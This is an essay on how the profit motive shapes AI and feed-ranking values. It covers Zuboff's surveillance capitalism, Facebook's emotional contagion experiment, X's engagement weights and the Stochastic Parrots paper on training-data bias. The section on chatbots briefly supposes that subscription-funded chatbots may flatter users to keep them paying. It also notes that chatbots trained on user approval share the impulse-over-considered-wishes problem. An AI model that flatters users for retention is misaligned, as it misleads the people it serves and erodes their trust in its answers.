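# AI ethics scholars on how the profit motive sets the values of AI systems

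## Shoshana Zuboff: AI as a product of surveillance capitalism

Companies build most of the AI systems that people use, and a group of critical scholars argues that the need for revenue determines the values of those systems more than any statement of principles does. "Values" here means what a system favours, ranks higher or says in practice, regardless of its makers' stated aims. The argument combines a factual claim, that commercial incentives largely set these values, with a moral claim, that the result does harm, and a reader can accept the first without the second.

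The scholars describe three ways the profit motive shapes the values of AI systems. A company chooses what a system is optimised for, and tends to pick something it can count and sell, such as clicks. It also chooses the training data, often whatever is cheapest to gather in bulk. And through salaries, grants and access to computers, it affects which research gets done, and so which faults anyone finds. Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, and the critics of social media feeds write mostly about what companies optimise for. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors wrote about training data in the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who became president of the messaging service Signal, wrote about companies' influence on research in an essay the same year.

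Defenders of markets agree that customers' money shapes AI systems, but they welcome this because a company that has to please its customers has a reason to build what they want. Other critics think developers' deliberate choices, such as written rules for how a chatbot should behave, shape these systems more than the source of revenue does.

### How prediction became a product

Zuboff set out her theory in the book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Surveillance capitalism is her name for a business that collects data on people's behaviour, predicts what they will do and sells the predictions. In her account, Google at first used its logs of what people typed and clicked only to improve its search results, so any value in the data went back to the users who supplied it. Investors grew impatient for revenue after the dot-com bust, and Google began using the logs to estimate who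 would click on which advertisement. The logs held far more data on users than the search engine needed, and Zuboff calls this excess "behavioural surplus". Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

In Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, advertisers are the customers and predictions of users' behavior are the product. Users supply the raw material for those predictions, so she rejects the popular saying that they are the product.

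A website can earn more from advertising if it can predict who will click. In a hypothetical case, an advertiser pays one dollar per click. If the site shows the advertisement to a thousand people at random and ten click, it earns $10. With good enough data to choose a thousand people who are more likely to click, it gets thirty clicks and earns $30. More data helps, as do new kinds of data from phones, cars and thermostats. But eventually it becomes easier to change what people do than to learn more about them, for instance by showing the advertisement when they are tired or making other options hard to find. Zuboff calls this step "economies of action", in which a company makes its predictions more reliable by causing the behavior it predicts. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that used virtual creatures to draw players to real places, including shops and restaurants that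 had paid for the visits.

In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) describes four stages in the development of surveillance capitalism, with AI entering in the second. In the first, companies turn behaviour into a commodity. In the second, the few companies that hold the data also gain the computers and specialists that can learn from it, which gives them control of AI and a large say in what anyone uses it to find out. In the third, they use that knowledge to steer behaviour from a distance. In the fourth, they can dictate terms to governments. Her example is the pressure that Apple and Google put on health authorities over Covid contact-tracing apps.

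Zuboff argues, in effect, that a system built this way would have no values. She uses the term "radical indifference" to mean that the system measures whether a message worked, regardless of its content, so persuading someone not to vote counts the same as selling that person a jacket.

Zuboff also blames a narrower cause than the scholars' general claim about the profit motive would suggest. She attributes the power to steer behaviour to one particular way of making a profit, the trade in behavioural data. She writes that this power does not come from the internet, from social media or from "even the profit motive per se".

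### The emotional contagion experiment

The theory's last and boldest step is from predicting behaviour to steering it. Zuboff's evidence for this step includes an experiment Facebook ran on its own users. For one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), a Facebook researcher and two colleagues with ties to Cornell University, altered the News Feed, the ranked list of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. They hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number, but stayed visible on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a matching share of posts picked at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts, which contained about 122 million words in total.

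| Posts held back | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts | Total words written, against the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) | 96.7% |
| Negative | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) | 99.7% |

The "points" are percentage points of all the words a person wrote, so the largest effect is one fewer positive word per thousand. The letter d is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread among individuals. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, and the largest here is 0.02. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would write less positively than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

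A critic at The Society Pages, a sociology site, complained that the effects were tiny and that such a large sample makes statistically significant results more likely. That is true, but a large sample makes small effects easier to detect without creating them. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used a different method and found that rain changed the emotional tone of people's Facebook posts and also the tone of their friends' posts in cities where it was dry. So some contagion is probably real. Kramer and colleagues argued that the effect mattered because, at Facebook's size in early 2013, even d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on counting words, which is a poor way to measure feeling. A word count can't detect sarcasm, and "not happy" contains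 a positive word.

Zuboff describes the Facebook experiment as manipulating "subliminal cues" to make users sad or happy, which goes well beyond the study itself. The researchers left out posts and measured vocabulary, not mood. Another Facebook experiment she cites supports her argument better. On the day of the 2010 midterm elections, the company showed a message about voting to some 61 million Americans, and the researchers estimated that it produced about 340,000 additional votes. That is a small fraction of the people who saw the message, but voting is an action with consequences outside Facebook.

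The last column of the table has had less attention than the emotional effects, and for a business it may be the one that matters. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words. That is a far bigger change than the shift in tone, and it concerns activity, which a company funded by advertising can turn into money. (Whether feeds ranked for activity go on to favour anger is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

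The episode is stronger evidence of the authority Facebook assumed than of its power to persuade. The company changed which of their friends' posts hundreds of thousands of people saw, and treated their acceptance of its data policy as consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent, and that as a private company it had no obligation to follow the federal rules on the subject. This fits Zuboff's complaint that such companies took the right to decide before any law established who had it.

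### Morozov, Doctorow and the question of persuasion

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, thinks Zuboff has mistaken ordinary capitalism for a new kind. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a long review of her book, Morozov (2019) argues that she emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism. On this view, companies gather data for the same reason they gather anything else, to beat competitors and hold on to markets. Selling predictions is one use of the data among several. A company that used its data only to improve its own service, as Google did in the early years that Zuboff views favourably, could become just as dominant. Banning the trade in predictions would leave the competitive pressure in place, and companies would respond to it in other ways.

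Zuboff's remark about the profit motive offers the start of a reply, because it matters who pays a company. A company that charges its users loses money when it displeases them, while one that sells predictions about its users can displease them considerably before advertisers object. Morozov could accept this difference and still say that the book gives it too much weight, since both companies are capitalist. But the disagreement is partly testable, because if Zuboff is right, a chatbot funded by its users should develop different values from one funded by advertisers.

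Cory Doctorow, a novelist and long-standing activist with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes the advertising industry's own sales talk. Companies that sell persuasion have good reason to exaggerate how well it works. Doctorow thinks these companies are dangerous because of monopoly, which leaves users nowhere else to go and funds the lobbying that keeps privacy law weak. Doctorow has since extended the point about exaggeration to the whole technology industry. Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*, reports a talk at Harvard in which Doctorow noted that investors value growing technology companies at about twice the multiple of earnings of mature companies. That valuation depends on promises to conquer new markets, and top staff, who receive much of their pay in shares,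 have a lot to gain when people believe those promises.

Zuboff's longest example of steering supports Doctorow's argument more than her own. She describes how Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign used Facebook's advertising tools to discourage unfriendly voters, including 3.5 million Black citizens whom it had marked for "deterrence". Her evidence that this worked comes partly from the campaign's digital director and a Facebook executive who called it the best digital advertising campaign he had ever seen, both of whom were praising their own trade. She also cites turnout figures, which show that Black turnout fell between 2012 and 2016 by 5.3 percentage points in the swing states, where the campaign is thought to have concentrated, and by 4.3 points elsewhere. Barack Obama's absence from the ballot is an obvious explanation for a fall in both groups of states. That leaves a difference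 of about one point that the messages might explain, though the two groups of states also differed in other ways. One point can matter in a close election, but it is far less than remote control of voters.

Zuboff has the stronger argument on monopoly. She agrees that a handful of companies dominate but denies that competition law addresses the underlying problem. Ten small companies that made their money by selling predictions would each want as much data as one large company does, and might compete harder for it. Doctorow can answer that ten small companies would find it harder to block a privacy law. They can both be right, and Doctorow accepts more of the scholars' factual claim than the dispute suggests. His best-known idea, "enshittification", describes platforms that first treat users well, then exploit them for the benefit of business clients, then exploit the clients as well. In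 this account, revenue determines what a system favours, and it can do so without mind control.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and co-authors, some of them employees of Facebook's parent company Meta, tested whether advertising makes a service worse for its users in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024). Facebook had for years shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users. The economists offered 53,166 people, some with advertisements and some without, money to give up Facebook for a month, and some of the offers were real. The typical user wanted about $32. There was no significant difference between the two groups, although the study was large enough to detect a difference of a little over $3. It seems that advertisements either bother people very little or are useful enough to make up for it.

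This is good evidence against one version of the moral claim, though not quite against Zuboff's. Both groups used a Facebook designed around advertising, and going without advertisements did not mean going without data collection. Users also cannot put a price on harms that fall on other people or that they have not noticed. When asked, people do say they care about privacy. In an essay for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, Zuboff cites a survey of more than five thousand people aged 16 to 24 in five countries, in which 88.8% ranked privacy as the most important of ten human rights. That figure is oddly high for a ranking of ten, and it may count everyone who called privacy important. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with what people accept in practice.

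### Chatbots and who pays for them

In December 2025 Zuboff told El País that AI "is surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand" (Nagovitch, 2025, *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*). In an Irish Times interview from two months after ChatGPT appeared, *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie* (2023), she complained instead that AI had come a long way with virtually no law to constrain it.

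The chatbot companies' actions partly bear out her statement to El País. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. The change initially excluded the European Union and Britain, and it left out subjects such as health and religion. This is close to a textbook case of behavioural surplus, because the assistant needs the conversation to answer and the advertising business uses it for something else. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It promised to keep advertisements separate from answers, to let no advertiser influence an answer and to keep conversations from advertisers. Zuboff attributes the plan to the company's need for new revenue to cover its vast expenses. OpenAI's move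 fits her definition less neatly than Meta's, since OpenAI had built its business on subscriptions and sales to companies, and it relies on a promise about answers that outsiders would find hard to check.

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. It said that its chatbot Claude would carry no advertising and that its money came from business contracts and subscriptions. It argued in part, as Zuboff might have, that advertising would give it a motive to prolong conversations whether or not that helped the user. A company funded this way may have many faults, but it does not sell predictions of its users' behavior, and calling it surveillance capitalism extends the term to any business that handles a lot of data.

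Zuboff supports extending the idea of surveillance capitalism to generative AI by quoting the campaign group Privacy International, which holds that generative AI was founded on the exploitation of personal data through scraping and processing. This is a real continuity in how companies obtain their material, but what they sell is different. A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and its buyer is usually the person or employer who wants the text it generates. Her claim that AI is a product of surveillance capitalism is therefore largely true of Meta, partly true of OpenAI and wrong about Anthropic, unless Anthropic changes its mind about advertising. Zuboff expects such changes. She told The Irish Times that Apple could withdraw its privacy promises at any time, and a company could withdraw a promise about advertising just as easily.

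The exceptions weaken Zuboff's version of the claim more than the scholars' wider one. A company that depends on subscriptions also has commercial reasons to shape what a chatbot says, since flattery may keep people paying and business customers dislike embarrassment. Commercial incentives can still set the values of such a system, but the incentives and their results will be different, as one would expect if it matters who pays.

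Software that acts for people could also revive the part of Zuboff's theory with the weakest evidence. Dans (2026), in *Surveillance Capitalism Gets Personal*, suggests that the race to build personal AI assistants may be a way to rebuild finely targeted advertising, though this is only a forecast. Doctorow objected that companies are bad at persuading people, but an assistant that books a hotel itself doesn't need to persuade anyone. If a hotel chain can pay to be booked, the company that runs the assistant can sell an outcome, which is where Zuboff said the trade was heading.

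### Abolition

Zuboff wants lawmakers to abolish surveillance capitalism. Zuboff argues that regulation is not enough, because harms such as disinformation stem from the mass extraction of data on human behaviour, and rules that address only those harms leave the extraction in place. The summary of *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026), an opinion article in El País, compares the industry's practices to child labour and slavery, which societies ended because they found them morally unacceptable.

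Abolishing surveillance capitalism would remove only a symptom if Morozov is right, and would leave the monopolies in place if Doctorow is right. Users would also lose something, because advertising pays for services like Facebook, which the typical user in the 2024 experiment valued at about $32 a month and got for free. On Zuboff's definition, abolition would rule out Meta's use of AI conversations to target advertising, but not necessarily chatbots that sell subscriptions or advertisements based only on the question on the screen. Zuboff's next book, still untitled in the trade listings, is about the contest between surveillance capitalism and democracy. Its publisher, Profile Books, lists it for 18 March 2027, while the bookseller Lehmanns expects it around May.

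## Feeds ranked by engagement: what the algorithm favours and what users want

Zuboff's theory is about why companies want data on people's behaviour. Critics of social media feeds look at one everyday use of that data, deciding which posts to show a person and in what order. Engineers call the software that does this a recommender system. On most large platforms it ranks posts by predicted engagement, meaning activity the company can measure, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. The critics say such a feed favours whatever provokes people, and that people would often choose something else. These claims are easier to test than Zuboff's claim about steering behaviour, because a researcher can collect two feeds from the same account and compare them.

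### How the score works

For each post it might show, the system estimates the chance that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. It multiplies each chance by a fixed weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Machine learning supplies the chances, using records of what people did with earlier posts. The company sets the weights.

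Twitter published its weights in the spring of 2023, a few months before it became X. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had done so before. After an early revision a like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. (An early reading in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, put a reply at 27 retweets. On the revised figures it is 27 likes.)

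Suppose the system is ranking two posts for a user. The first is a friend's account of a walking trip, which she would be glad to see. The second is a politician's sneer at people like her, which she would rather not see but might well reply to. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation counts only likes and replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with the 2023 weights |
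|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's walking trip | 20% | 1% | 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235 |
| Politician's sneer | 2% | 5% | 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.685 |

The sneer wins by nearly three to one, although she is ten times as likely to like the friend's post.

X has since replaced this system. It released the new system's code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The new model predicts about sixty things a user might do. In JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5, which rises to 20 for an original post if the user and the poster follow each other. With the ordinary weights, the sneer still ranks above the friend's post, by 0.26 to 0.15. If the friend and the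 user follow each other, the friend's post rises to 0.30 and comes first.

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one person will take an action, so it is wrong to say that one reply to a post equals or cancels out a certain number of likes. Rare actions also need large weights to make any difference to the total. Some weights are negative. In Mick's tally in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight for a predicted tap on "not interested" was −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 some months later. At the August figure, a 0.3% chance that the user would tap it on the sneer would be enough to put the friend's post ahead, even without the bonus for mutual followers. The formula can therefore register dislike, but only from people who use the button, and it counts arguing back as a sign of interest.

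### Why critics call the weights values

A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer and see more advertisements. It can count millions of clicks and replies every hour, but it takes much longer to find out whether someone will still be using the service next year. Ziv Epstein, a researcher at MIT, says in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that platforms use engagement because it is easy to measure. Platforms then test ranking changes on random groups of users and keep the changes that hold people's attention.

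Critics argue that a feed can favour angry posts even if nobody wants it to, because the system ranks posts using weights that someone chose with the business in mind. Twitter's 2023 code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, which linked ranking directly to revenue.

But a ranking algorithm's weights do not reliably indicate what a feed favours, so researchers have to examine the posts it shows. Narayanan warned that doubling a tweet's score does not necessarily double its reach. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* that in February 2023 paying subscribers were no more visible in the ranked feed than unverified users.

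### Anger on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with its chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions the author was expressing, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it attacked the other side.

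Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The accounts people chose to follow were already fairly angry and hostile, and the ranking increased both tendencies.

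Participants' answers about what they wanted were more mixed than the critics suggest. They slightly preferred the ranked feed over all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological feed for political tweets, by 0.18. The ranked feed also left them feeling more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, which were all the emotions measured. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that a company wants users to come back.

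Participants gave these reactions to single tweets moments after reading them, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But unlike most earlier work on emotion and engagement, the comparison holds constant whom each person follows.

### Whose values X amplifies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about their principles, whereas Milli and colleagues had asked about tweets. The survey covered 19 basic values from a standard psychological scale, such as tradition, caring and conformity to rules. The researchers used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They could then compare, for each person, the values they professed, the values in posts from accounts they followed, and the values in the subset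 of those posts that X's ranking was more likely to promote.

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank order and 0 none. The correlation between users' values and those the algorithm promoted was negative, at −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the clearer finding is that the ranking works against Democrats' stated values and is close to neutral for Republicans'. The algorithm promoted conformity, security and tradition most, and demoted caring and concern for others.

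The researchers suspect that replies are the cause. Likes and reposts matched people's values well in both parties (0.22 to 0.41). Replies barely matched them for Republicans (0.06) and were slightly negatively related to them for Democrats (−0.07). Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but replies had a weight of 13.5 in the 2023 score. If the predictions matched those proportions, replies would have contributed at least about as much to the score as all the likes and reposts together. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts would then see more of them, and argue more.

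This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The study is observational, and its data on people's own engagement covers only 961 actions by 149 participants, of which roughly 65 were replies. Posts with Republican values may also attract more engagement from everyone on X. Stanford's summary says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper doesn't show this, since most of the engagement consisted of likes and reposts of content that matched people's values.

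The best support for the explanation came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he told users it was "no longer true" that the algorithm favoured replies, but also that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait". He said X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts and cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the boost adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which quadruples the weight, and no outsider has measured the effect on ragebait. Mick reports that later code can also remove the reply points from posts that fish for replies, but couldn't confirm that X had turned this on.

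Bier concedes that a weight in X's algorithm led it to show people posts that made them angry, which supports the critics on the facts. Bier's account gives less support to the view that an advertising business is bound to do this, because X changed the weight and is still an advertising business.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

An angrier feed does not necessarily change users' politics. Academics working with Meta ran the largest tests of this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In the main experiment on ranking, which Guess, Malhotra and colleagues published in 2023, some users got a chronological feed instead of the usual one. They used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not detectably change. A companion paper found that reshared posts spread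 political news but did not detectably affect beliefs.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a similar test on X without the company's help and got a different answer. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. X let people pick their own feed, and 1,206 of the participants had been using the chronological one beforehand. The experiment moved half of these to the ranked feed and half of the other 3,759 to the chronological one.

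| Change, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every result in the middle column except the last row is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. The effects are modest. People who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. Most of the change came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

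The right-hand column reconciles the two experiments. Meta's users had already used the algorithm for years, so the 2020 study could only test switching it off, and on X switching it off had no effect either. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed changes whom people follow. At the end, 8.0% of the chronological group followed a conservative account, against 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed. People who go back to a chronological feed still follow those accounts. Two earlier experiments loosely fit this explanation. People who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarised, and leaving it in 2020 seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance.

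Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. The experiments also covered different platforms in different years, X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020. Even so, the null result among the 3,759 is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the shift in the other group, so finding no effect from switching an algorithm off is little evidence of what it did when people first started using it. Neither experiment supports the common claim that feeds make partisans hate each other more, at least over a few weeks or months.

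The conservative tilt is less clearly a result of the profit motive. In the X study, the ranked feed held 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, interprets this as a by-product of engagement, because the algorithm promotes what people react to, which in that place and year was more often conservative. Efstratiou and colleagues' reanalysis of the data from the 2023 Twitter study is compatible with his interpretation. The ranking made right-leaning accounts more visible, but the gain disappeared after allowing for how agitating their posts were, for their verification status and for attention from Elon Musk, who had bought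 Twitter the previous autumn. Musk's account appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 of 376 people, and in the chronological feeds of 94. Agitation sells advertising, but Musk's prominence may owe more to his ownership of the company than to what makes it money, and the critics' argument about profit doesn't cover that.

### Does engagement show what people want?

The main defence of these feeds is that engagement is the best evidence of what people want. Economists have generally trusted revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want) over stated preferences (what they say they want when asked). It is easy to say in a survey that you would like more foreign news. If you then spend the evening watching football clips, a company that filled your feed with foreign news would be overriding your choice.

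Some evidence supports this defence. Later studies found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had blamed YouTube's recommendations. Likes and reposts on X track people's values. Participants in the Twitter study slightly preferred the ranked feed overall.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan answered the defence with a mathematical model of a user whose preferences are inconsistent. One part of her reacts on impulse to the next post, while another knows how she would like to spend her time. Both parts affect what she does, so her activity alone doesn't reveal what the second part wants. In a made-up case, reading each post takes time that would be worth one unit to her elsewhere. On one feed she reads ten posts worth three units each and stops, which leaves her 20 units better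 off. On another she can't stop, so she reads forty posts worth half a unit each and ends up 20 units worse off, even though this feed gets four times the engagement.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the preprint of the Twitter study, credit the model with suggesting ways for a platform to check whether it is serving impulse at the expense of considered wishes. The model is also awkward for the critics. A company that cared only about its users' happiness would still pick the second feed if it judged them by their activity. Greed isn't needed to make the mistake. The profit motive matters more afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to look for the mistake and whether to correct it if that means less time on the site. (The same problem arises with chatbots that companies train on users'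 approval.)

Ranking by engagement does not seem to give users the political posts they want. People who had just read the tweets said they wanted fewer of the political ones the ranking picked.

The defence is more convincing for the feed as a whole. Other studies point to a similar gap. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults easily distinguished the news that draws engagement from the news they thought a good feed should put first. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set up feeds around values they had picked, and the order of posts did not correlate with that of their engagement feeds.

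### Ranking by stated preference

An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new feed. This feed was happier than Twitter's ranked feed, and less angry, partisan and hostile.

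Most of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents, and so fewer attacks on their own party. Attacks on the opponents stayed at about the same level. How readers felt about either party afterwards did not differ significantly between the new feed and Twitter's. Twitter's ranking had shown people angrier tweets, but also more from their opponents than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets against 11%). A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people hear mainly from their own side. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around people's values carry the same danger, though he guessed that many people do value hearing from others.

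Twenty tweets is a small pool, and half of them came from the engagement ranking. A platform with millions to choose from might find civil posts by political opponents that people would be glad to read. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility. This greatly reduced the hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. But the tie-break reflects the researchers' preference, so someone other than the user is still choosing what the feed favours.

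Companies might not lose much money by relying less on engagement to rank feeds. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can keep users coming back. In a separate experiment on X, moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce liking or sharing. Many platforms already use some survey answers but still rank mostly by engagement, partly because few people answer surveys, while everybody leaves a record of clicks.

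## The Stochastic Parrots paper: whose values a language model learns

Text from the web is almost as cheap to collect as clicks, and developers of language models collect it in bulk. Google's BERT learned from 16 gigabytes of text in 2019, and its Switch-C from 745 gigabytes two years later. A model that learns to predict the next word in this text also picks up the attitudes of the people who wrote it. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that those people are a skewed sample of humanity, and that collecting more text in the same way does not correct the skew. Their co-authors were the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who was credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and, like Gebru, left Google in a dispute that began with the paper.

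### From people to training data

Young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionately large share of the internet's text, and the sites that developers favour draw on an even narrower group. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 Pew survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors have found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls.

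Some people leave the large sites or lose their accounts. Bender and colleagues cite research documenting several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left the senders' accounts up. People who feel unwelcome may move to smaller sites, which a crawler, the program that gathers pages by following links, is less likely to find. For instance, some older people in America and Britain prefer to write about age discrimination on blogs, and crawlers tend to miss blogs with few links to and from other sites.

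Finally, developers filter the pages the crawler collects. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained software to keep the web pages that most resembled GPT-2's training set, so Reddit users' taste also governed the selection of pages they had never linked to. Nobody had measured what else this filter removed. The developers of another large collection, which Google used for Switch-C, removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list filters out pornography and some hate speech, but because it includes "twink", it also filters out pages that gay men write for one another.

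A calculation with invented numbers shows why a larger dataset doesn't help. Suppose two groups are equally large, but at each of four stages (going online, staying there, being found by the crawler and passing the filter) the second group's writing is 80% as likely to get through as the first's. After all four stages it is 0.8⁴, or 41%, as likely to survive, so the second group supplies 29% of the text instead of half. A developer who collects a hundred times as much text in the same way will still get 29% from that group, because a bigger sample reduces random error but not selection bias.

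The model can then widen the gap. If 71% of the text uses one phrase for something and 29% uses another, a model that always chose the likelier phrase would never use the second. (Most chatbots choose with some randomness, which softens the effect.)

Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the population, but their evidence does not fully support this. The surveys they cite show who uses certain sites, not what those people think, and Reddit users chose the web pages GPT-2 was trained on but did not necessarily write them. Nobody had compared the opinions in a training set with an opinion poll. The paper has stronger evidence about what the models of the time had learned. One study it cites found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Another found that GPT-3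 could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts. It also counted 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data, and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

### Value lock and the documentation budget

A training set also stops at a date, while society keeps changing. Bender and colleagues use "value lock" for the risk that technology built on language models keeps older, less inclusive views in place after people's views have changed. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote or revised articles on earlier cases. A model trained before that would have learned from the older, less complete coverage. Even a later model might miss the change, because new ways of describing something make up a tiny share of a very large training set.

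The paper then argues that training a large model was so expensive that even big companies probably couldn't repeat it often enough to keep up with changing views. It mentions a cheaper option, fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small set of new text. This might work, but someone would still have to find text that expressed the new views and then check that the model had learned them.

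"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" proposes that before collecting any data, developers should set aside money to document where the text comes from, why it is included and whom it might harm. They should then collect only as much text as they can afford to document. Otherwise they build up "documentation debt", meaning that their dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. If a model trained on that dataset treats some group badly, outsiders can't trace the fault.

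This limit would probably have ruled out GPT-3 and everything larger, along with whatever good those models have done. "Stochastic Parrots" considers one such loss, better automatic captions for deaf people, and answers that larger models are not the only way to get them. Careful selection also puts somebody in charge of choosing the data. The paper accepts this, noting that any working definition of sexually inappropriate language will agree with some people's views and conflict with others'. But it argues that the choice should be made openly and with the people likely to suffer from it.

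### Where profit comes into it

"Stochastic Parrots" examines scale, cost and data as causes, and its argument is not about profit. The 2021 paper does note that institutions seem to be competing to build ever larger models, and that most language technology serves people who can afford an Alexa or an iPhone. But it appeals to researchers, asking them to plan more carefully.

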